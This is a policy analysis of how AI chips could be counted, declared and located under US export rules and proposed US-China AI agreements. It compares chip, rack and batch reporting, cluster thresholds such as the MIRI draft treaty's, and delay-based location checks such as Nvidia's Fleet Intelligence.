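The United States has created a place where someone could count one group of chips on their way to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, BIS reviews exports to China of Nvidia's H200, and of comparable or weaker chips, case by case instead of presuming refusal as it did before. It still presumes refusal for shipments to China from outside the United States, so an H200 finished in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China.

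Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, that the detour exists so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The tariff applies to certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

An independent laboratory must review every shipment while the chips are in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and may not hold a stake in any party to the sale. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth do not exceed the figures in the license application. It may do so on a representative sample that it picks from a batch. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave.

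BIS's published rule does not require the laboratory to count the chips or record their serial numbers. Requiring both would be a small change, since the chips are already there and the laboratory opens some of the boxes. BIS could then compare the customs entry for a shipment, the laboratory's list and the export filing. If 10,000 chips came in for a Chinese customer and 9,900 went out, the other 100 would have to be in the United States.

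BIS already needs quantities for another part of the same rule. For any one model, the total processing performance exported to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, so applicants must report how many units they have shipped to those customers. BIS can apply this limit without identifying individual chips, and a treaty limit on a country's total capacity could also use quantities, although checking them would require identifying the chips.

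Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy could let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, though Beijing has been choosing which imports to approve. If the chips travelled in eight-chip servers, there would be at most 125,000 boxes to scan. But the count would end at the American border. Tang and Tran expect the licenses to be hard to audit inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who ends up with them. Accelerators bound for other countries need not pass through a laboratory. China would also have little reason to accept a count by laboratories that American law requires to be free of Chinese control, so an agreement would need a body that both governments trusted.

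### One order, counted three ways

Suppose a cloud company orders 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, the size of Nvidia's large Blackwell systems. The order takes 1,389 racks, the last only partly filled. Assuming a round 40 racks per shipment, it travels in 35 shipments. The seller and the buyer each report the delivery. The last column uses the US government's estimate that one electronic export filing takes three minutes.

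| Unit of report | Entries from one side | Entries from both sides | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 100,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Rack | 1,389 | 2,778 | 139 hours |
| Shipment | 35 | 70 | 3.5 hours |

The hours overstate the work, because a company with an inventory system would generate the entries with software. The number of entries matters more for the officials who have to follow up on errors. If one entry in a thousand led to a query, this order would lead to 200 queries if reported by chip, about three if reported by rack, and most likely none if reported by shipment.

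Reported in groups of 72, some 40 million transfers a year worldwide would make about 556,000 entries, or 1,500 a day. Reported in shipments of 2,880, they would make about 14,000, or 38 a day, compared with about five notifications a day in New START's first year. The actual number of entries would be higher, because accelerators reach the server builder as separate packages or modules and travel in racks only afterwards, and many resellers deal in a few servers at a time.

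### Splitting a batch among three buyers

Suppose one 40-rack shipment goes to a distributor instead. The register shows a batch of 2,880 accelerators. The distributor sells 16 racks to a cloud company, 14 to a research institute and 10 to a trading company, and reports three sales of 1,152, 1,008 and 720 accelerators. The quantities add up to 2,880, so any limit on total capacity still works.

A year later, customs officers in another country seize a smuggled server. If the register holds only quantities, they cannot look up the identifiers on its chips. If the original shipment's record lists all 2,880 identifiers, they can trace the chips to the distributor but cannot tell which of its three buyers had them. To know which buyer to question, they need a record of the 72 chips in each rack and the racks in each sale.

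If reports gave only quantities, the trading company could also ship its ten racks abroad and borrow ten from the cloud company for the day of an inspection. With rack lists, the inspector could tell whose chips they were.

The lists cost almost nothing to store. Batch reporting saves work in handling messages, but only if somebody still records every chip, so the choice is about who holds the detailed list.

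Nuclear operators number each item at the plant but report to the IAEA by batch, both in their regular reports and in periodic listings. They give inspectors an itemized list only when the inspectors come to verify the stock. Companies might prefer this system for accelerators too, since a rival government would not receive a record of where every chip they own is. But the IAEA usually has operators prepare these lists by the day before the inspection, and a chip owner with a day's notice could write a list that matched whatever was in the building.

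To stop owners from rewriting their lists, the seller could compute a cryptographic hash of each rack's list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and put the code in the batch report. The list would stay private until an inspection, when the inspector would recompute the code to see whether the owner had changed anything since the sale. The hash would not help detect a list that was false from the start.

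### Mixed pallets, repairs and missing chips

Some shipments hold several models, and an entry for "500 accelerators" could hide the strongest among the weakest. The nuclear definition of a batch avoids this by putting items with different specifications in different batches, so a pallet with three models needs three entries. A batch may also be a single item, which covers the reseller who ships one server. But batch reporting saves the most work for large cloud companies, whose inventories are probably in good order anyway, and the least for the small traders among whom accelerators most easily go missing.

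A harder objection is that batches may be split later, and a batch identifier loses its value once the batch has scattered. The IAEA's form has two codes for this, one for the amount taken out of a batch and one for the amount added to another. The operator must report both at the same time, and the two totals must be equal within each report. In the example, the distributor would take 40 racks out of the old batch and add 16, 14 and 10 to three new ones. This rule helps somewhat even if the distributor ignores it, because the 40 racks would stay on its account and an inspector who came to see them would find them missing. An agreement on accelerators should not copy the form's option for a receiver to enter "UNKNOWN" as the shipper's batch name, because a smuggler could use it to break the link between the old batch and the new one.

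Repairs also split batches, one chip at a time. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications' replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, more than a quarter of 72-chip racks would lose at least one original chip within a year, and about 60 percent would within three years, so the lists would need regular updating. If the rule about boundaries applied, the owner would send a message only when a chip left the site, and would correct the rack's list at the same time.

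Finally, a batch can look complete from outside and still be missing chips. A thief might take eight chips from each of ten racks and leave the labels in place. The usual solution is for inspectors to open some racks at random, as the H200 laboratories may open some boxes. This works well if the thief has taken a little from every rack, but if only ten of 1,389 racks are short, opening ten at random has about a 7 percent chance of finding at least one.

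Seals can reduce how many racks inspectors need to open. The IAEA puts tamper-indicating seals on containers whose contents its inspectors have already verified, and if a seal is intact, they don't have to measure everything again. Its electronic seals also log each opening and closing. For accelerators, a factory or laboratory could seal a rack after reading every chip in it, and each later receiver would check only the seal. This would cover transport and storage, where a report is hardest to check from afar. Once the rack is in service, technicians have to open it for repairs, and an inspector who doubts its contents would have to query each chip and compare it with the list.

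## The case for declaring only clusters above a threshold

Racks in service usually work in large clusters on a shared task, and an agreement on AI development would mainly be about those clusters. New START had to account for each missile because one missile can destroy a city. A single accelerator can do very little alone, so several writers treat the cluster as the counterpart of the missile. Governments would declare every cluster above a certain size, but not smaller holdings.

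Declaring only large clusters is appealing because they are few and hold most of the world's computing capacity. But accelerators in clusters below the threshold would go unreported, so the case depends on where an agreement sets the threshold and how easily an owner can stay below it.

### What governments would declare under Article V

The most complete version of such a rule is Article V of the MIRI draft treaty. It covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. A building would therefore need three eight-chip H100 servers to have a covered cluster, since two servers only reach the threshold without exceeding it. Because sharing a building is enough, 2,000 accelerators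 on pallets in a warehouse would also count, even if they had never been switched on.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 partly because few private individuals own that many H100s. A training run large enough for the draft to prohibit would take two years on a cluster that size. They think a lower threshold would be hard to enforce. In their view, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 are an unclear case, and clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They expect that enforcing a threshold of 16 will already be a challenge, but say it might have to fall to 8.

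Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. By the same deadline, the government would submit a register of the location, type and number of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days, twice as often as New START required. The threshold determines which chips enter the register, but covered chips can still be listed individually.

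Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and the technical body would have to approve it first. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left Votkinsk and did not need approval. Taken literally, the paragraph on transfers has no lower limit, so it would cover a single accelerator sold by one shop to another. If an accelerator changed hands four times on its way to a data center, the notice periods alone would add eight weeks. A workable version would probably need a minimum size for transfers too, or standing approval for regular routes.

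The threshold could change without a new treaty. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the council above the technical body, initially made up of the United States and China, agreed to keep it.

### Largest clusters first

An appendix to the draft sets out the order in which governments would bring clusters under monitoring.

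| Deadline | Clusters covered, in H100-equivalents | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Officials and inspectors go to the sites and stop chips from leaving |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Investigators use sales records and interview people who build data centers |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners move chips from small clusters into secured facilities |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Authorities look for the remaining small clusters |

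The last row is consistent with the 120-day deadline in Article V. Owners of every covered cluster would have to report by about day 100, and the following two years are for finding owners who did not. The first row depends on Scher and colleagues' assumption that governments will have begun locating clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

They also describe a slower start, in which governments would declare clusters above 100,000 in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give intelligence services time to build up their search, but also give a cheating government more time to hide chips. They cite the 1963 test ban treaty as a precedent for starting with what can be checked. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

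Declaring the largest clusters first makes sense only if they hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. They fitted the distribution to a 2025 data set of AI supercomputers compiled by Konstantin Pilz and others. In Scher and colleagues' chart, most of the chips enter the register early, while most of the clusters enter late.

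### How many sites would report

Public counts of data centers allow a rough version of the same calculation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. At the midpoints of these ranges, 830 and 20,000, sites become about 24 times rarer when the size threshold rises a hundredfold, or roughly five times rarer for each tenfold rise.

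If sites ten times larger are five times rarer, each tenfold size class holds twice the capacity of the class below it. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, at sites that each hold between 10 and 1 million. The five size classes then hold capacity in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A threshold of 10,000 covers the top two classes, which hold 24/31 of the capacity, or about 77%. The number of sites in each class is its capacity divided by its average site size, which is a little under three times the lower limit of the class.

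The ranges are wide, so small sites may be more common than this. At one extreme, with 335 large sites and 30,000 smaller ones, sites become almost ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so every size class holds about the same capacity. The last two columns show this case.

| Threshold, in H100-equivalents | Sites reporting | Share of capacity | Sites reporting if small sites are more common | Share of capacity |
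|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 210 | 77% | 170 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 90% | 1,700 | 60% |
| 100 | 5,500 | 97% | 17,000 | 80% |
| 16 | 20,000 | over 99% | 109,000 | 96% |

A threshold of 10,000 gives around 200 sites in either case, which one small office could handle. But the reports might miss 4.5 million or 12 million H100-equivalents, and nobody could tell which from the reports. At a threshold of 1,000, about 2 million or 8 million would still go unreported. Lowering the threshold to 100 adds only 4,400 sites in the first case and closes most of the gap. In the second case, it adds more than 15,000 sites and still leaves a fifth of the capacity unreported.

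With an update every 90 days, a threshold of 1,000 would produce roughly 4,400 declarations a year in the first case, and a threshold of 16 would produce about 80,000. Software could produce most of them, but inspectors would have to visit at least some of the sites to check them.

The data-center counts supply only the shape of the distribution, and they include many buildings without accelerators. AI clusters may be more concentrated, because companies have recently invested so heavily in very large sites. Public evidence does not yet settle this. In the first case, about 36 sites above 100,000 would hold half the world's capacity, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified sites holding only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI may have missed many large sites, because it looked only for those it could confirm from public sources, or the chips may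 be more scattered than the first case assumes.

### Where other proposals and US rules draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only four set a threshold. Besides the MIRI draft, two set a limit on computing speed, given here in H100 equivalents at about 10^15 operations per second per chip. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters of about 100 H100s or more and prohibit those above about 10,000. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. The fourth proposal limits only the total computation used in training, so a data center could not tell from that limit alone whether to report.

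US export rules have used much higher thresholds, though for licensing rather than reporting. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, let a buyer in a middle group of countries import up to 1,700 H100s without a license, according to Tom's Hardware. Beyond that, companies without special approval could buy a combined 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could buy up to 320,000. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

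Its own replacement got as far as a draft with several tiers. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. According to a summary of their report by TrendForce, a market research firm, an exemption would require the chip maker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that stopped them from being linked into large clusters. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their governments, and installations near 200,000 might face visits by US officials. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring investment in American data centers or security guarantees.

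The Commerce Department sent the draft rule to other agencies for comment in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. A current official described the draft's contents as preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

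A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip capacity. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 units each. The rule also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for small shipments (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

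The only one of these thresholds now in force is about 47 times as high as the one in the MIRI draft. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad, whereas Scher and colleagues want to monitor everything that could train a dangerous model over a couple of years. An agreement that only capped the largest training runs could use a threshold closer to the American one.

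### Reporting changes of ten percent

A threshold can also apply to changes. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Under its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, states told each other once a year how many weapons each of their units held. Between these exchanges, a state had to notify the others if a unit's holdings in any category of weapon changed by 10 percent or more. A regiment that had declared 50 tanks had to report a gain or loss of five, but not of four.

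The CFE states measured change from the last annual exchange, so small changes in the same direction added up. A unit that lost two tanks in March, two in May and one in July would reach 10 percent in July. If they had measured from the previous day, a unit could have shrunk to nothing without triggering a message.

For accelerators, a similar rule could replace most of the transfer notices under Article V. A data center that declared 20,000 accelerators would send a message once its holding had changed by 2,000, and would report smaller changes in its next 90-day update. But data centers vary in size far more than military units did, and a percentage rule lets the largest sites lose the most accelerators without sending a message. A site of 100,000 could lose 9,999 this way, enough for a large cluster elsewhere.

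An upper limit would fix this. If the trigger were 10 percent or 500 accelerators, whichever is smaller, a site with 200 accelerators would report a change of 20, and a site with 100,000 would report a change of 500. Routine repairs would rarely reach the limit, since the larger site would have only about 450 failures a year and would normally replace the failed chips.

### Staying just under the line

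Under any threshold, an owner can hold up to that amount at each site without reporting it. A company that wants to keep 10,000 H100-equivalents off the register needs only one site if the threshold is 10,000, ten if it is 1,000, and a hundred if it is 100. Under the MIRI draft it would need 625 sites, each with two eight-chip servers.

Hundreds of sites need leases, power contracts and technicians, and each additional person might reveal the sites. The sites would also have trouble working together. Scher and colleagues set the 25-gigabit limit above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, and a private link faster than the limit would make two sites a covered cluster. A slower link would not do so by itself, but the sites would still be covered if their chips were networked to share a task, which an inspector would have to prove.

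Technical progress weakens this protection in two ways. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so the threshold would have to fall over time. Methods that need less communication also make it easier to train a model across many small sites. In the distributions above, each tenfold cut in the threshold would multiply the number of reporting sites by about five or ten. Even if the threshold stays fixed, better chips bring owners of fewer and fewer chips over it. By Epoch AI's conversion, seven of Google's seventh-generation TPUs already add up to slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents.

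### Adding up what belongs together

The MIRI definition counts chips together if they share a location or a network, but not if they only share an owner. A company with 16 H100s in each of 625 unconnected offices would own 10,000 of them and have no covered cluster. The draft tries to close this gap by prohibiting governments from breaking up clusters to escape the definition, and anyone from rotating unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring. But whether an arrangement breaks these rules depends on its purpose. A company with many branches may have ordinary reasons to put two servers in each, and a government that helps a company hide chips will accept whatever reason the company gives.

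Adding up all the chips one owner holds avoids the question of purpose. If a company's total exceeded the threshold, it would have to list all its sites, whatever their size. US officials have considered counting this way for exports to China. They discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 Nvidia H200s, with comparable AMD chips counting toward the limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

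An owner could respond by setting up a separate company for each site. The American rule of November 2026 deals with this by using the location of the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An agreement could similarly presume that an owner that will not name its parent is above the threshold. This would work less well against companies whose real owners hide behind relatives or employees, since the official records would show no common parent.

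The same rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows the weakness of a definition based on networks, because operators can rearrange their networks to suit it much faster than they can move buildings or change owners.

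Rented capacity needs a third kind of total, by customer. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unconnected cloud providers. It controls 7,000 in all, but no provider exceeds the American line of 758, and the rule adds sites together only if they are linked. To detect this, the providers would have to report their large customers to an authority that could combine the figures. An agreement that limits training would have to cover rentals, but one that only counts hardware could ignore them, because the chips would appear in the providers' own declarations if the threshold were low enough.

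### Reports of sales below the line

Sellers can also report small sales. Article V includes a loose duty to monitor sales, which Scher and colleagues would apply to any sale above one H100-equivalent. If a trading company buys two eight-chip servers from each of 30 resellers, none of the sales looks unusual, but they total 480 accelerators. An authority that received all 30 reports, each with the buyer's company number, could ask where the servers were.

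These reports would also cover chips that leave declared clusters. Large cloud companies will retire millions of older accelerators over the coming years, and many will go to small buyers. A chip that passed from a site with 50,000 chips to a workshop with eight would disappear from the register unless the sale was reported. A sale report would at least show the authority who bought it first.

But reporting small sales would bring back some of the paperwork that the threshold was meant to avoid. Sellers could reduce it by filing one list a month instead of a message for each sale. The November 2026 rule already requires monthly reports for otherwise exempt shipments to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The sellers' lists would not need to be as accurate as the cluster declarations, because their main purpose is to show who is accumulating chips.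 They would still not catch 30 buyers who appear unrelated, and they would not work in countries where resellers do not file.

The withdrawn American draft dealt with splitting differently, with software that would have stopped buyers from joining small lots into a large cluster. As long as the software kept working, it would matter less who owned the chips or how many sites they occupied. Like attestation keys, such a lock would be useful mainly against private owners, and a government would still have to declare its own holdings.

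## The case for checking locations instead of relying on reports

Whether a government declares single chips, batches or clusters, it mostly passes on what companies have told it, and a company that diverts chips will file paperwork that looks correct. On 1 October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. Bloomberg has also reported finding Nvidia Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Gigabyte later confirmed that those servers had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. A register based on reports from sellers and buyers could easily have continued to list them in Malaysia.

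Accelerators in service can provide better evidence of their location than reports do. They are connected to a network, and many hold a private key that proves their identity, so an authority could check where they are without visiting or taking the owner's word. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways of checking chip exports and rated only location checks based on signal delay as both highly effective and not invasive.

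### How a delay limits the distance

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating accelerators because GPS signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's 2024 study for IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, concluded that schemes based on signal delay were the most promising.

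These schemes rely on trusted "landmark servers" at known locations. A server runs attestation on the chip, as an inspector could on site, and measures the time between sending the random number (the challenge) and receiving the signed reply. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

The measured round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

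Suppose the server is in Singapore and, according to the papers, the chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and everything north of it. It does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta could also reply that quickly.

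The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables do not run straight and routers take time to pass signals on. The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond this takes adds 100 km to the circle's radius. A second server in another city gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot shorten the minimum time the signal needs to travel. If a chip in China answered through a relay in Singapore, the signal would still have to travel to China and back. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private fiber link could make a distant chip appear close. This works if the server estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, but not if it assumes the fastest possible fiber. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, the circle around Singapore would extend only 1,500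 km, well short of Hainan.

### Tests and software in use

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on rented GPUs whose users cannot ask the chip for a signed identity. The test recognized each chip by its physical fingerprint, the small differences between chips of the same model, and used round-trip times to landmark servers to estimate its location. It placed an Nvidia B200 within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100 within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Those distances, which correspond to round trips of about 0.8 and 3 milliseconds at the speed of light in fiber, would both be small enough to distinguish Johor from Hainan.

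Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar system to track its TPUs across its data centers and protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register, describes how Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, works. Each data-center GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate. Software in the data center collects the chip's power draw, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs these data using the certificate, and sends them to an Nvidia server for checking. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which would be about half a percent of a world stock of 20 million.

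A wider system would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chips' firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. About 400 H100s cost $12.5 million. If 20 million accelerators each answered once a day, the servers would handle about 230 replies a second.

Delay measurements are also much stronger evidence of a chip's location than internet addresses. In October 2026 the security firm Lava looked for Nvidia monitoring software that owners had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava found 4,724 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 of the recent B300 model. Lava cautioned that owners could route traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. If a landmark server in Shanghai had received signed replies from the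 32 chips within two or three milliseconds, there would have been little doubt that they were in China.

### When a chip does not answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks work only after a data center installs and networks the chip, so they would not detect diversion during shipping or storage. Servers that a dealer sends straight to China, and that never go online elsewhere, would never contact a landmark server. An authority would notice the missing responses only if there were a record of when those servers should have started responding.

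A chip's failure to reply is ambiguous even if the chip is installed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* explains that a quick reply from a server's vicinity is evidence that the chip is there, but a slow one is not evidence that it is elsewhere, because its host can add delay or stop responding. An owner who has sent chips to China can hide the move by keeping them from replying. If one in 200 accelerators were switched off, broken or disconnected at a given time, 100,000 chips would fail to reply for innocent reasons. Investigators could look first at groups of chips that stop replying together, but rack maintenance produces the same pattern.

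The remedy is to require owners to explain why a chip has stopped responding, or produce it, within a fixed time, say a week. The burden would then fall on them, as it does when they fail to return a chip for a random check. The rule would also affect honest owners whose networks had failed, so the follow-up would need to start with a question and lead to a visit only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

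A copied key could also defeat a location check. A small device in Singapore with the key would answer the landmark server in time while the real chip worked in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of keys, so that there would be no secret to copy. In small tests, the method recognized the same chip with up to 100 percent accuracy, but a large system would need a very low error rate. If the method failed to recognize one genuine chip in a thousand each day, 20 million chips would produce 20,000 false alarms a day.

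Scher and Thiergart describe a sturdier design in which a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator and a small secure processor that both governments trust. Attempts to open the enclosure or extract the key would destroy the chip. They estimate the design would take one to two years to develop, and that it would take another year to mass-produce the enclosures and fit them to existing chips.

### Locating chips inside China

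The United States wants to know whether an exported chip has stayed out of China, and it can check this from far away with a server in Singapore. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to verify. Both countries would lawfully hold millions of accelerators, so the check would have to establish whether a chip is at the site its government declared. Seoul is roughly 900 km from both Beijing and Shanghai, so measurements from a landmark server there could not distinguish a chip in Beijing from one in Shanghai. The landmark servers would have to be close to the data centers, inside both China and the United States.

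Whoever controls one of those landmark servers can falsify its measurements, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Each government might run servers on the other's territory, or a body that both trusted might run them all, but neither arrangement exists. Nvidia runs the servers its own system depends on, and the results are meant for audits by BIS, so Beijing would not accept the system as it stands.

The check also covers only enrolled chips. Chinese accelerators would need a similar feature, which China would have to provide. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Location checks could fail in the same way, by confirming the position of every declared chip while missing undeclared ones.

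Cameras could monitor chips that are powered off. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material between visits, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for accelerators. Each camera would sign its pictures with its own key and stand in view of another camera, so that nobody could cover one without being recorded. Since software can now fake live video, they would add laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary. This equipment could show that nobody had removed pallets from a warehouse, provided that someone had checked their contents on arrival.

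### The objections to tracking

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, would create security weaknesses, and would impose costs on honest American companies while smugglers found ways around it.

Hoefer's feasibility argument has weakened since he made it in May 2025, because Nvidia now has location software on more than 100,000 GPUs. A proxy network could reroute the signals, as he objects, but that would only lengthen the delay, so it could not make a chip in China look as if it were in Johor. He is right that an owner can switch the feature off, that the authority would then face many false alarms, and that a location means little by itself. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check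 would give the same result for both.

Lava's findings give his security argument some support. Nvidia's own DCGM Exporter, a common monitoring tool, exposed the GPUs, and Lava also found a serious flaw in it, since fixed by Nvidia, that let outsiders crash the monitoring. DCGM Exporter is not a location tracker, and many of the exposures came from owners who had left it open. But any added software can contain such flaws, and a list of where the world's accelerators are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A bare delay check discloses less than Fleet Intelligence because it doesn't need power draw or temperature data.

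The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* extends the argument to allied countries that depend on American technology. Supporters answer that the proposed law would not require a way to control chips remotely. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a set area. That would keep the government from demanding a kill switch under this law, but it would not stop a manufacturer from building one.

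Chipmakers also worry about losing customers' trust. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and other alleged risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Buyers who suspect that American chips report to Washington have a reason to buy from Huawei, and they would be more suspicious if American law required the reporting.

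### Nvidia's change of position

In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* reported Nvidia's view that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would exploit them. By December, Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software that customers could choose to install. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would appear first on Blackwell chips and that Nvidia was looking at ways to support two older generations.

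In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, recalling that Nvidia's technical staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so this rests on Foster's word. In October 2026 Nvidia still called smuggling "a nonfactor" in its response to Lava's findings.

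On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery. The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described Nvidia's new openness to government limits on exports as a notable shift. Nvidia was under heavy pressure when it made the announcement. Its dealings with a Singapore-based customer under investigation for export violations had become a scandal, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before the Senate Banking Committee three days later.

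The requirement weakens the claim that tracking cannot work, because Nvidia would be unlikely to make customers install software it believed was useless. But it applies to only one kind of customer. Universities, resellers and American companies' foreign data centers would not have to install the tool, nor would buyers of other makers' chips. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A neocloud that planned to divert its chips could accept the condition, receive the chips and never turn the software on.

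### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group followed in the House six days later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) described the bill at that time as requiring location verification on export-controlled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

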